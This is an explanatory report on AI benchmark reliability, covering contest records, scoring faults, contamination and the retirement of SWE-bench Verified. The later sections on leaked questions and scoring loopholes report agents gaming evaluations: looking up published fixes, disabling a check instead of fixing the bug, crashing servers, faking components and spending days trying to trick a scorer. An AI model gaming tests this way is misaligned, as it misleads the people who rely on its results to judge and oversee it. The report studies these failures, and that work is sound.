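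The program around the model mattered far more than chance. Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in the researchers' own simple program and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the simple program and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead therefore shrank from 32 points to half a point when both models ran in R2E-Gym. Time limits can matter too, since an agent on a slow server may run out of time on a task it would otherwise have solved, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not vary them.

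A stable overall score can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test on which one model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points across five runs. Of the 32 items, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only in some runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, includes an expense claim on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This is a single, deliberately chosen case, but such variation would matter to a company that wants to automate its expense claims.

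### What a reproducible entry has to publish

To rescore an entry, other people need the entrant to publish every raw answer, the answer key and the exact version of the scoring program. To re-implement the test, they need the questions and a precise written definition of a correct answer.

Rerunning takes much more:

- the model's weights, or at least a fixed version of it
- the full prompts, including any worked examples and their order
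- the sampling settings, the random seeds, the number of runs and the maximum length of an answer
- the hardware, the software that runs the model, the batch size and the number format
- for an agent, the surrounding program, its tools, its time and step limits, and a log of each run

Few developers publish all of this. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers on systems that combine a language model with search, tools or several prompts, and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. An entrant with a commercial model can publish everything except the weights. Outsiders can then rescore the answers at any time, but they can rerun the model only while the company keeps that version available.

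The exact version of the harness is easy to overlook. In April 2025, a user ran the latest version on an NVIDIA model and could not reproduce the score on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The user started a discussion, *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, and asked which version and commands Hugging Face had used.

### Community-reported results

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a replacement that does not require the company to run every model itself. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* explains that the creators of a test can register it as an official benchmark and supply a file that specifies how to run it. Anyone can then report a model's score, which is stored with the model's files and appears automatically on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. The scheme was due to start with four benchmarks. A later Hugging Face page, *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, combines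 open models' results from 11 benchmarks.

This costs Hugging Face much less, but it gives up the old leaderboard's main advantage, which was that one organisation ran every model the same way. If people follow the specification file, it should prevent a repeat of the MMLU confusion, but it can't ensure that they use the same hardware or report a typical run rather than their best one. The site keeps a history of changes, which InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) presents as making submissions transparent and reproducible. The history can show that somebody changed a score, but not whether the score was right. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes labels that separate verified results from community-provided ones. These labels are more useful than the history to someone choosing a model. In August 2026 the documentation still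 described the scheme as a work in progress.

Many scores will still appear elsewhere, in papers, blog posts and the logs of evaluation harnesses. In the same month, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format for such results. Developers and outside evaluators can submit results to it. If their submissions include the scoring method, a reader who finds two different MMLU scores for one model can see why they differ without comparing the code of three programs.

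## What submission records show about tuning

Research papers usually present the final version of a method and leave out most of what the researchers tried along the way. In Parameter Golf, by contrast, every entry was public, including hundreds that set no record. Each entry came with its code and date, and often the number of the earlier entry it started from. Anyone can look up which change came first, how soon other people copied it and what the organisers rejected.

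The records still have large gaps because entrants chose what to submit. An entrant who ran a hundred trials and submitted the best one left the same kind of record as one who ran a single trial. Some entrants chose to describe their failures. lukacf, who worked with a coding agent, reported 12 experiments between the first idea and the entry, including those that failed. *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (Idan3011, 2026) lists four methods that did not work. Without notes like these, readers can't tell how many trials a gain took or how much of it was luck.

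Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the record to estimate what each technique contributed. They collected all 2,037 pull requests from the contest and removed duplicates, entries without a usable score and scores below 0.9, which left 1,430 scores. OpenAI had verified only 61 of these, about 4%, and most of the others came from a file that the entrants had filled in themselves. The researchers identified the techniques in each entry by searching its title, write-up and settings for keywords covering 84 techniques. They checked the verified entries by hand, but in the unverified ones the search could miss a technique with an unusual name or count one that the entrant had mentioned but not used.

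### How the best score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058

Paudel and Sheshappanavar divide the contest into three phases. The table shows the best verified score at the start and end of each phase, and the phase's share of the total improvement.

| Dates | Best score | Share of the fall | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18–23 | 1.224 to 1.119 | 63% | Sliding-window evaluation, six-bit weights, weight averaging |
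| March 23–April 22 | 1.119 to 1.064 | 33% | Larger vocabulary, repeated layers, test-time training |
| April 23–30 | 1.064 to 1.058 | 4% | Longer test-time training, smaller refinements |

One of the largest early gains came from overlapping the blocks of test text, which gave each scored token more context without changing the model. This method, called sliding-window evaluation, moves a window of 1,024 tokens forward 64 at a time and scores only the newest 64. The gain of 0.032 was almost a third of the first phase's improvement and about a fifth of the whole contest's.

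The other major change was to how entrants stored the weights. The baseline used eight bits per weight, which allows 256 values. Six bits allow only 64 values, but four weights then fit in the space of three. Switching to six bits freed about four million bytes, which entrants used to add two layers and make part of each layer 50% wider. Rounding weights this coarsely normally harms a model, so many entrants used quantisation-aware training, which applies the same rounding during training so the model can adjust to it. Many also used GPTQ, which compensates for each rounding error by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded.

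Gains in the second phase took more work. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a history by the entrant leon2k2k2k, explains how late entries got 17 processing steps out of 11 stored layers by running layers three to five three times. Repeating layers took up no extra space but slowed training, so entrants turned it on only after 35% of the training time. Another entrant, romeerp, added special tokens for capital letters, which freed vocabulary entries that had been used to store "the", "The" and "THE" separately.

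On March 25, near the start of the second phase, lukacf submitted an n-gram entry, and other people built on it the same day. These dates don't support Paudel and Sheshappanavar's account, in which entrants began to combine neural models with n-gram counts in the last phase. They also attribute the final verified drop, from 1.061 to 1.058, to test-time training on longer sequences.

### Why a late technique looks better than it is

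To measure a technique's apparent effect, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compare two averages:

Δ_k = average BPB without technique k − average BPB with technique k

A positive value means that entries with the technique scored better. But scores improved throughout the contest for many reasons, and a technique introduced in April appears only in April's entries.

Suppose 900 entries from March average 1.20 and 200 from April average 1.08. Half of the April entries use a new technique that has no effect. The entries with the technique average 1.08, and the remaining entries (900 from March and 100 from April) average 1.188. The formula therefore gives the technique an effect of 0.108.

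The actual figures show signs of this adoption-timing bias. Brotli, a general-purpose file compressor, has an apparent effect of 0.149, nearly all of the contest's total improvement of 0.166. Switching to it took one line of code and freed some space in the file, so it can hardly account for that much. The apparent effects of the ten top-ranked techniques add up to 1.53, more than nine times the total improvement.

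The bias can also hide a real effect. The researchers say sliding-window evaluation appeared to have an effect near zero because nearly every competitive entry used it, leaving no good comparison group. Its direct effect on an unchanged model was 0.032.

### Comparing only the strong entries

To address this problem, Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the calculation using only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, which removed most of the early entries. Nearly all the apparent effects fell to about zero, and those of GPTQ, Brotli and repeated layers became slightly negative. The researchers conclude that the original figures mostly reflected when people adopted each technique.

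That is probably right, but the new comparison introduces another bias because it selects entries by score, which is also the outcome being explained. Suppose a technique lowers every score by 0.02, and lower is better. Entries without it are spread evenly between 1.08 and 1.14, and entries with it between 1.06 and 1.12. Among entries below 1.10, the first group averages 1.09 and the second 1.08, so the measured effect is 0.01, half the true one. The effect shrinks because the technique brings some weaker entries just under 1.10, and including them raises its group's average.

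An entry that scored below 1.10 without GPTQ must have had some other advantage, which may have been a good idea or a fault in its scoring. A small negative effect therefore does not mean that GPTQ made models worse.

Techniques also tended to appear in groups. Among the 429 entries, repeated layers appeared together with parallel residuals, a way of running two parts of a layer side by side, 1.8 times as often as they would have if chosen independently. If two techniques nearly always appear together, comparing average scores cannot show which one helped. Even so, the 12 most common techniques appeared in 222 different combinations, and the most popular combination made up only 6% of the entries.

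A better comparison would be between each entry and the one it was copied from. The two usually share most of their code and often appeared within days of each other, so timing would matter much less. But many entries changed several things at once, and only new training runs with one technique switched on or off could separate the effects of those changes.

### The n-gram result

One technique, n-gram backoff, kept a large effect among the strong entries (0.080, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.10). It looks for the longest recent sequence of tokens that matches the current one and tries shorter sequences if it finds no match. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that n-gram blending improved even entries that were already competitive.

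Their own numbers make this doubtful. Every entry in the comparison scored below 1.10, so the entries without n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.10. The entries with it were 0.080 better, so they must have averaged below 1.02. But no verified score in the contest was better than about 1.057. The result must therefore depend on unverified scores lower than any the organisers could confirm.

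Those are the scores most likely to be wrong, since the organisers had ruled many n-gram caches invalid and the 0.9 cutoff removed only the most extreme cases. lukacf's entry was a milder case. It scored 1.116 without its n-gram cache and 1.024 with it, so the cache moved a fairly ordinary entry into the group below 1.10. In April a volunteer reviewer, MatoTeziTanka, found that the program used the correct token when looking up its counts, which the organisers had already ruled against. The reviewer wrote that more than 15 similar entries had been closed, and that models resubmitted without the cache scored between about 1.10 and 1.15. A program drafted this review from a template and MatoTeziTanka spot-checked it, so the count may not be exact, but the review quotes the faulty line of code.

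Idan3011's entry went through 11 versions. Four successive versions reported 1.069, 0.978, 0.941 and 0.939, all of which would have passed the 0.9 cutoff, and the score later reached 0.272. An attempt to make the probabilities sum to 1 raised it to 0.392. Another entrant, AnirudhRahul, then corrected a remaining error in that calculation and got 1.513, much worse than the model's 1.148 without n-grams. Idan3011 withdrew the entry and wrote that the gains had come from the error.

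Only about 21 of the 429 entries (5%) used n-gram backoff, so a small number of invalid scores could produce the result. If valid n-gram entries were no better than the rest, averaging 1.075, and invalid ones averaged 0.95, then 13 or 14 invalid entries would produce the whole effect. The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it is calculated on the assumption that the scores are correct.

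PPM, a related technique with a similar problem, is an old compression method that predicts the next byte from the last few bytes. It was also among the few techniques that kept a significant effect, between 0.025 and 0.032, among the strong entries. Neural models in the contest predicted whole tokens, so entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes before they could mix the model's predictions with PPM's. If a token had n bytes and probability p, they gave each byte a probability of p^(1/n), so that the product was p.

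This does not produce valid probabilities. leon2k2k2k, in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, gives an example with three possible tokens. Two are two bytes long and start with "a", each with a probability of 0.25. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so "a" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 as the next byte. "b" gets 0.5, so the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

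leon2k2k2k then scored one model in three ways:

| Method | BPB |
|---|---|
| Neural model alone | 1.083 |
| With PPM, equal split between bytes | 1.032 |
| With PPM, valid byte probabilities | 1.121 |

The apparent gain of 0.051 became a loss of 0.038. The word "today" shows why. After "tod", the model gave "a" and then "y" probabilities close to 1, so these bytes should have received almost no penalty. The equal split instead gave every byte of the token the same penalty. PPM also gave the last two letters very high probabilities, so it seemed to reduce their penalty a lot, even though the model had already predicted them.

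The PPM entries that leon2k2k2k examined scored between 0.90 and 1.014, so most or all of them would have passed the 0.9 cutoff. One of them was leon2k2k2k's own, which makes the criticism more credible. Earlier, the person who opened *Legality clarification* had asked the organisers for a ruling and suggested that the method would be valid if the rules required probabilities for bytes rather than tokens. The three-token example shows that the method fails under that reading too. However, leon2k2k2k tested only one configuration of PPM, which other entrants had chosen for use with the faulty scoring. A version tuned for valid probabilities might help a little.

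Some evidence suggests that n-grams can make a small, genuine contribution. According to leon2k2k2k's history, one method for boosting likely tokens had three parts, two of which looked at the correct token before scoring it. Entry 1514 removed those two and kept the third, which was still in use in the final record. So n-gram counts probably contain some information that these models lack, but the effect of 0.080 is not good evidence of how much. Paudel and Sheshappanavar could check the effect by removing every entry that the organisers rejected or never reviewed and rerunning the test.

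### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants have competed since 2024 to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on web text as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The baseline took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast, according to an analysis by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

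As in Parameter Golf, some of the easiest gains came early. In *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code collection, the second record cut training time from 45 minutes to 31.4 by using a better learning rate and rotary embeddings, an established way of encoding each token's position in the text.

METR used Claude Code to help classify every record by how original its main idea was. Simple changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, and moderately difficult ones together made training about 21 times as fast. The more original ideas account for the rest of the speedup, multiplying that speed by about 1.5. Grouped by origin, ideas taken directly from papers or libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and new inventions by 1.6.

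These factors may undervalue original work. The third record introduced Muon, a new training algorithm that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. If later entrants got some of their gains by tuning Muon, METR's method would credit those gains to tuning. The classifications are also one analyst's judgement. Still, new ideas became more common as the contest went on, appearing in only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

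By 2025, individual improvements had become very small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant, lists 16 changes behind a fall from about three minutes to two minutes and 20 seconds. Each saved between half a second and four seconds, and the estimates add up to 28 seconds. In one odd case, training ran faster when the model had 56 or 72 adjustable numbers controlling the strength of various connections than when it had 64. The contestant suspected that this had to do with how the chips read memory, but wasn't sure. A gain like that is real on this hardware but could easily disappear on a different machine.

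Many of the gains carried over to larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, another analysis of the speedrun, describes a second track with a model nearly three times the size. Most of the progress there came in essentially one step, when someone applied the improvements from the small track. The gains were only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size of the original. This is good evidence that the contestants did more than fit one small model's quirks, although all the models were trained on the same kind of text. The analysis also suggests that there was some over-optimisation for the benchmark.

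The speedrun's record list omits more than Parameter Golf's does, because it contains only successes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR later interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup had taken about 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At this rate, the 33-fold speedup reached after 82 recorded steps would have taken around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, but even if the true figure is half as large, the record list leaves out most of the work.

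Agents can run far more failed trials than people can. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code ran about 10,000 experiments on a track where the aim is to use the fewest training steps. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The company published the number of runs, so readers can judge how much searching the gain required. METR found no run counts for the four speedrun records credited partly to AI agents by April. In a July post, METR (2026) warned that such reports favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

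### BabyLM: rank and controlled comparison

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits how much text can be used to train a model. On its Strict-Small track, the training collection can contain at most 10 million words, and the model can be trained on at most 100 million words, counting repetitions. The overall score is the average of nine measures, which cover grammar, general knowledge, tracking objects in a story, and how closely the model's behaviour matches human reading and word learning.

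*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries made by the team's automated research system. On September 8, 2026, they ranked first and second on the public leaderboard, with scores of 42.25 and 42.02. The best entry from anyone else scored 41.80, and some neighbouring entries were 0.01 apart.

Differences of this size say little about which model is better. One of the nine measures, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has 103 questions with four choices and 100 with two, and each set counts for half. For a model near the level of guessing, as all the leading entries were, the standard error on this test is about 3.3 points. Dividing by nine gives 0.37 points of uncertainty in the overall score from this test alone, more than the gap between first and second place. (The uncertainty in the gap itself could be smaller if the two models tend to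 get the same questions right.)

The choice of measures also affects the ranking. The model with the best average on the seven language tests (53.59) came eighth among the ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare, because it had a negative score on the two measures of human-like behaviour.

Yang and colleagues therefore do not use the ranking as evidence that their training method works. They continued training one model in two ways, one ordinary and one with the new method. Two runs of the new method, with different random seeds, both produced a better overall score than ordinary training. Because both versions started from the same model, differences in earlier techniques cannot explain the result, as they could in the Parameter Golf averages. The comparison therefore tests whether the method works, which the public ranking cannot do. However, two runs are not many, and the researchers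 used the same nine measures as the leaderboard, so the result needs repeating on other tests.

### What the contests have in common

In Parameter Golf, almost two-thirds of the improvement came in the first six days, partly because OpenAI had deliberately made the baseline simple. The best score improved by 13.6% from the start of the contest, but by only 5.5% from March 23. Early progress was also fast in a three-month chemistry contest that Kaggle ran in 2019, in which entrants predicted magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule. The organisers reported that entrants had matched the organisers' own best published methods within three weeks. A large early gain may therefore mainly show how much room for improvement the baseline left.

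Entrants to Parameter Golf began copying each other almost immediately. OpenAI notes that entry 60, by notapplica, combined improvements from entries 42 and 50, and probably also 39. Entry 65 introduced a way to blend each token with the one before it, and 548 entries eventually used it. On the day lukacf posted the n-gram cache, another entrant extended it from sequences of five tokens to seven. Copying spread good ideas quickly, but people often left inherited settings alone. According to leon2k2k2k's history, entry 287 introduced a rate for averaging a model's weights that stayed the same in every later record. The use of one value in hundreds of entries therefore doesn't mean that each entrant tested it separately.

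Mistakes spread the same way. On the contest's last day, entry 2014 had a reported score of 1.0576, and others soon followed with 1.047 and 1.043. The test text was the first 50,000 documents in the collection, but a widely copied script set aside only the first 10,000, so the models had trained on 80% of the test documents. Most of the entrants did not know. One entrant had fixed this fault eight days earlier, but the fault returned the same day, and that entrant's own score of 1.043 was affected. The leak improved scores by only about 0.01 to 0.015, so no cutoff for implausible scores would have caught it.

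Most winning entries in these contests combined many small changes to existing methods. OpenAI had seen this in its 2018 Retro Contest, in which entrants wrote programs to learn unfamiliar levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The best results all came from tuning or extending known algorithms. Because entrants could see their scores on the leaderboard's test levels, OpenAI ran the top ten programs on new levels at the end. The order changed only slightly, so most of the leaders' gains from tuning carried over to the new levels.

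## Leaked and worn-out questions, and how organisers replace them

A leaderboard may use the same questions for years, whereas a contest ends in weeks or months. Over that time, the answers can get into training data, agents can look them up during the test, and models can find ways to score points without solving the task. Even without these problems, the best systems may eventually score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. All four problems have affected SWE-bench Verified, which came out in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

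### What models remember

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had memorised the published repairs for the test's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. All three could reproduce the accepted repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had seen the repairs and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model look for such hints.

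OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but without a count, they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software introduced it.

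Liang and colleagues, whose experiment Prathifkumar (2025) summarises, gave models only the description of a fault and asked them to name the file that contained it. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary familiarity with popular software, which would also help a real user.

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data for test questions. They can reword the questions instead, because a model that memorised the originals should do worse on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measure this as

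effect = (original score − paraphrase score) − (the same gap for a clean model)

The subtraction is necessary because some paraphrases are harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng tried the method on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found an average effect of 18.7 points, compared with about zero for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

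Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on four tests, separately for the original questions and the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and none of these models moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all the scores together. This is reassuring about the broad order, but the models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 and varied widely in ability, so small changes in score were unlikely to reorder them. A shift of three places can also matter a lot at the top, and none of the four tests involves repairing software. One deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when the researchers switched to paraphrases.

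### Answers found during the test

An agent can also find an answer that its model never saw in training. Each SWE-bench task comes with a copy of the project, including a record of past changes. That record should have ended before the repair the agent is asked to make, but some official versions included later changes. *Background*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how users discovered in 2025 that agents were reading them. The SWE-bench team has since removed the later history.

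NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation records for cheating. A program flagged suspicious runs and staff checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman give these results:

| Test | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | 0.2% |
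| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench and CVE-Bench test hacking skills. All the figures are averages over several models, and they are lower bounds because the program could have missed cases. According to CAISI, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks (1%) on SWE-bench Verified with improper repairs, and the other four models passed none that way. Five tasks is more than the gap between the top two models on that test in September 2026. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer, and none succeeded.

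Some newer agents look up answers far more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI agent to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The reviewing agent judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and most of the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, while Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points.

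Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks whose repairs it looked up. It retrieved the repair on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points. Similarly, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a frontier model had copied the published repair on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. Counting every lookup as a false success would therefore overstate how much lookups raised the score.

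### Loopholes in the scoring

On CVE-Bench, an agent has to prove that it can exploit a specific software flaw, for instance by making a server stop responding. Some models overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the flaw, and the scoring program accepted this because it only checked whether the server was down. CVE-Bench has since closed several loopholes. On one SWE-bench Verified task, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a safety check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

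Dan and colleagues found that some agents without internet access built fake versions of software components they couldn't download. The tests passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy of the project. METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents taking a security test in July 2026 spent days trying to trick its scoring program into accepting cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

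### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and several entries were too close to rank reliably. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

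They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the task's description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

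The fault rate for the whole test is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. Still, the 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, no honest score could exceed 83.6%. Yet the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard had reached 97.0% by September, so the leader passed at least 67 of them. It may have memorised the repairs, found them while working on the tasks or guessed what the tests required. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks. The score is a poor guide to which leading model is better at programming, because any of these explanations could account for it.

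OpenAI also argues that gains on the test increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not measure how much of any gain came from memory. The faulty tasks alone were reason enough to stop using the test for frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the test "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

### Repairing the questions

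OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some were unfairly hard, while others could be passed with incomplete work.

Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark that autumn. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. If the tests required something that the description didn't mention, the engineers corrected the description and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the new description. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They also blocked web access during the benchmark and scored every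 entry in a clean copy of the project.

Old and new scores are not comparable, because both the tasks and the rules changed. Keeping the tasks public lets outsiders check them but doesn't stop models from reproducing memorised repairs. The revision also left loopholes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong solutions that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, including a program that only lists the 16 queries used in the tests. This doesn't mean that any ranked system used such a trick.

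The repaired test was already near its ceiling when it came out, with Claude Opus 5 solving all but four tasks (99.4%). Dan and colleagues therefore picked out 51 hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, though the low scores are partly a result of the selection. Even these tasks did not separate the top four systems.

### Fresh questions on a schedule

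LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add recently released questions, while SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting new software bugs. The K Prize went further by collecting its questions after entrants had submitted their systems. New questions protect against memorised answers, and against lookup if nobody has published a solution yet, but they don't prevent scoring faults. New coding tasks, for example, can be as unfair as old ones because a project's own tests check for one particular repair.

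The organiser has to keep finding questions, checking them and running models on them. It can publish each set after use so that outsiders can check the scores. But a model that scores 60% in September may be better than one that scored 60% in June, because September's questions may have been harder. The most direct solution is to run the older models on the September questions too, if they are still available.

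Another solution is for organisers to repeat some questions, called anchor items, in every round. Suppose an older model gets 60% on both the anchors and June's new questions, and a newer model gets 70% on the anchors and 60% on September's new questions. These scores would suggest that the newer model is better and September's questions were harder. But if the newer model gained its extra ten points by memorising the anchors, the models may be equally good and the new questions equally hard in both rounds. Organisers therefore need to keep the anchors secret or check them regularly for contamination.

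### Newly published text

For some purposes, an organiser doesn't need to write questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well models predict text that has just appeared. Its July 2026 set has 7,000 samples of news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. It tested 80 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The score is the compressed size of the text as a percentage of its original size. This is 12.5 times the bits per byte used in Parameter Golf, so lower is again better.

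The best model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. The test has no answer key that could leak and no written answers that a scoring program could mark wrongly. Anyone with the same text and an open-weight model can recompute the score.

The name is too strong, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge in describing the limits. A new article may repeat older text, and developers do not always say exactly when their training data ends. The July set also becomes less safe with each new model that might have trained on it, so the organisers have to collect more text and run the models again. Scores from different months are not directly comparable, because one month's text may be easier to predict. A recently trained model may also do better on news simply because it knows more about recent events.

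The method gives little information about how well a finished chatbot or coding agent works. Tan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.88 between the compression rate on technical text and accuracy on MMLU. Models that compress better tend to score higher, partly because larger models do better at both. Model size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in the overall compression rate.

### Private questions with published methods

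In M-GATE, the test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert and colleagues keep the questions private but publish their prompts, scoring rules and question-writing method. They also release ten to twenty sample grammar sentences per language that never counted towards a score. Another team could build a similar test, but it couldn't rerun the original to check a score.

Keeping the same questions makes it easier to compare models over time, and Burkert and colleagues label each version of the test so readers know which scores can be compared. But they don't replace the questions regularly, so the risk of a leak grows as they test more models. Some companies receive the questions under ordinary terms of service, which may not forbid training on the questions.

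In the grammar task, models judge whether sentences are correct. The companies receive the sentences without the answers, and half contain errors, so training on them would not by itself teach a model which ones are right. This protects well against accidental contamination, but a company determined to cheat could have linguists label the hundred or so sentences in each language fairly quickly.

### Retirement

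*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 tests, calls a test saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a test as saturated once any model reaches 80%, and finds that 27 of 52 tests had reached that point. The first definition is more useful because a large, well-made test can still separate models well after one of them scores 80%.

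Retiring a test stops people from reading too much into tiny differences, and it costs the organiser almost nothing. If the questions were secret, the organiser can then publish them for outsiders to check. The main drawback is that nobody can compare later models with earlier ones on the same scale. A test that is too easy for the leading models can still help people choose a cheaper one. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, systems below the frontier scored between 87.2% and 97.5%. An organiser could therefore stop ranking the leaders but keep testing smaller models.

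Hugging Face ran the entire Open LLM Leaderboard, so it could close it. OpenAI could stop reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified but couldn't stop others from using the benchmark, and Vals AI was still ranking models on it in September.

### What laboratories report and drop

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and now recommends that experienced developers write new tests specifically for models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, confirms the fault in SWE-bench's project histories and says that the model's developers switched to the corrected version. Cursor no longer considers its model's standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable and prefers a test built from private code.

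Independent evaluators have changed their practices too. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. At AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, staff read the records of its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results. AISI acknowledges that they may have missed some cheating.

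The reasons for dropping a test are often less clear. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Several models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so the companies may have considered these tests too easy. They may also have wanted to save money or report only the tests that made their models look good.

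It is also uncertain how much of this change is due to leaderboards. Public rankings made SWE-bench Verified important enough to audit, and public tasks and records made its faults easier to find. But OpenAI and Cursor also needed reliable tests for their own work and might have made the same changes without public rankings.
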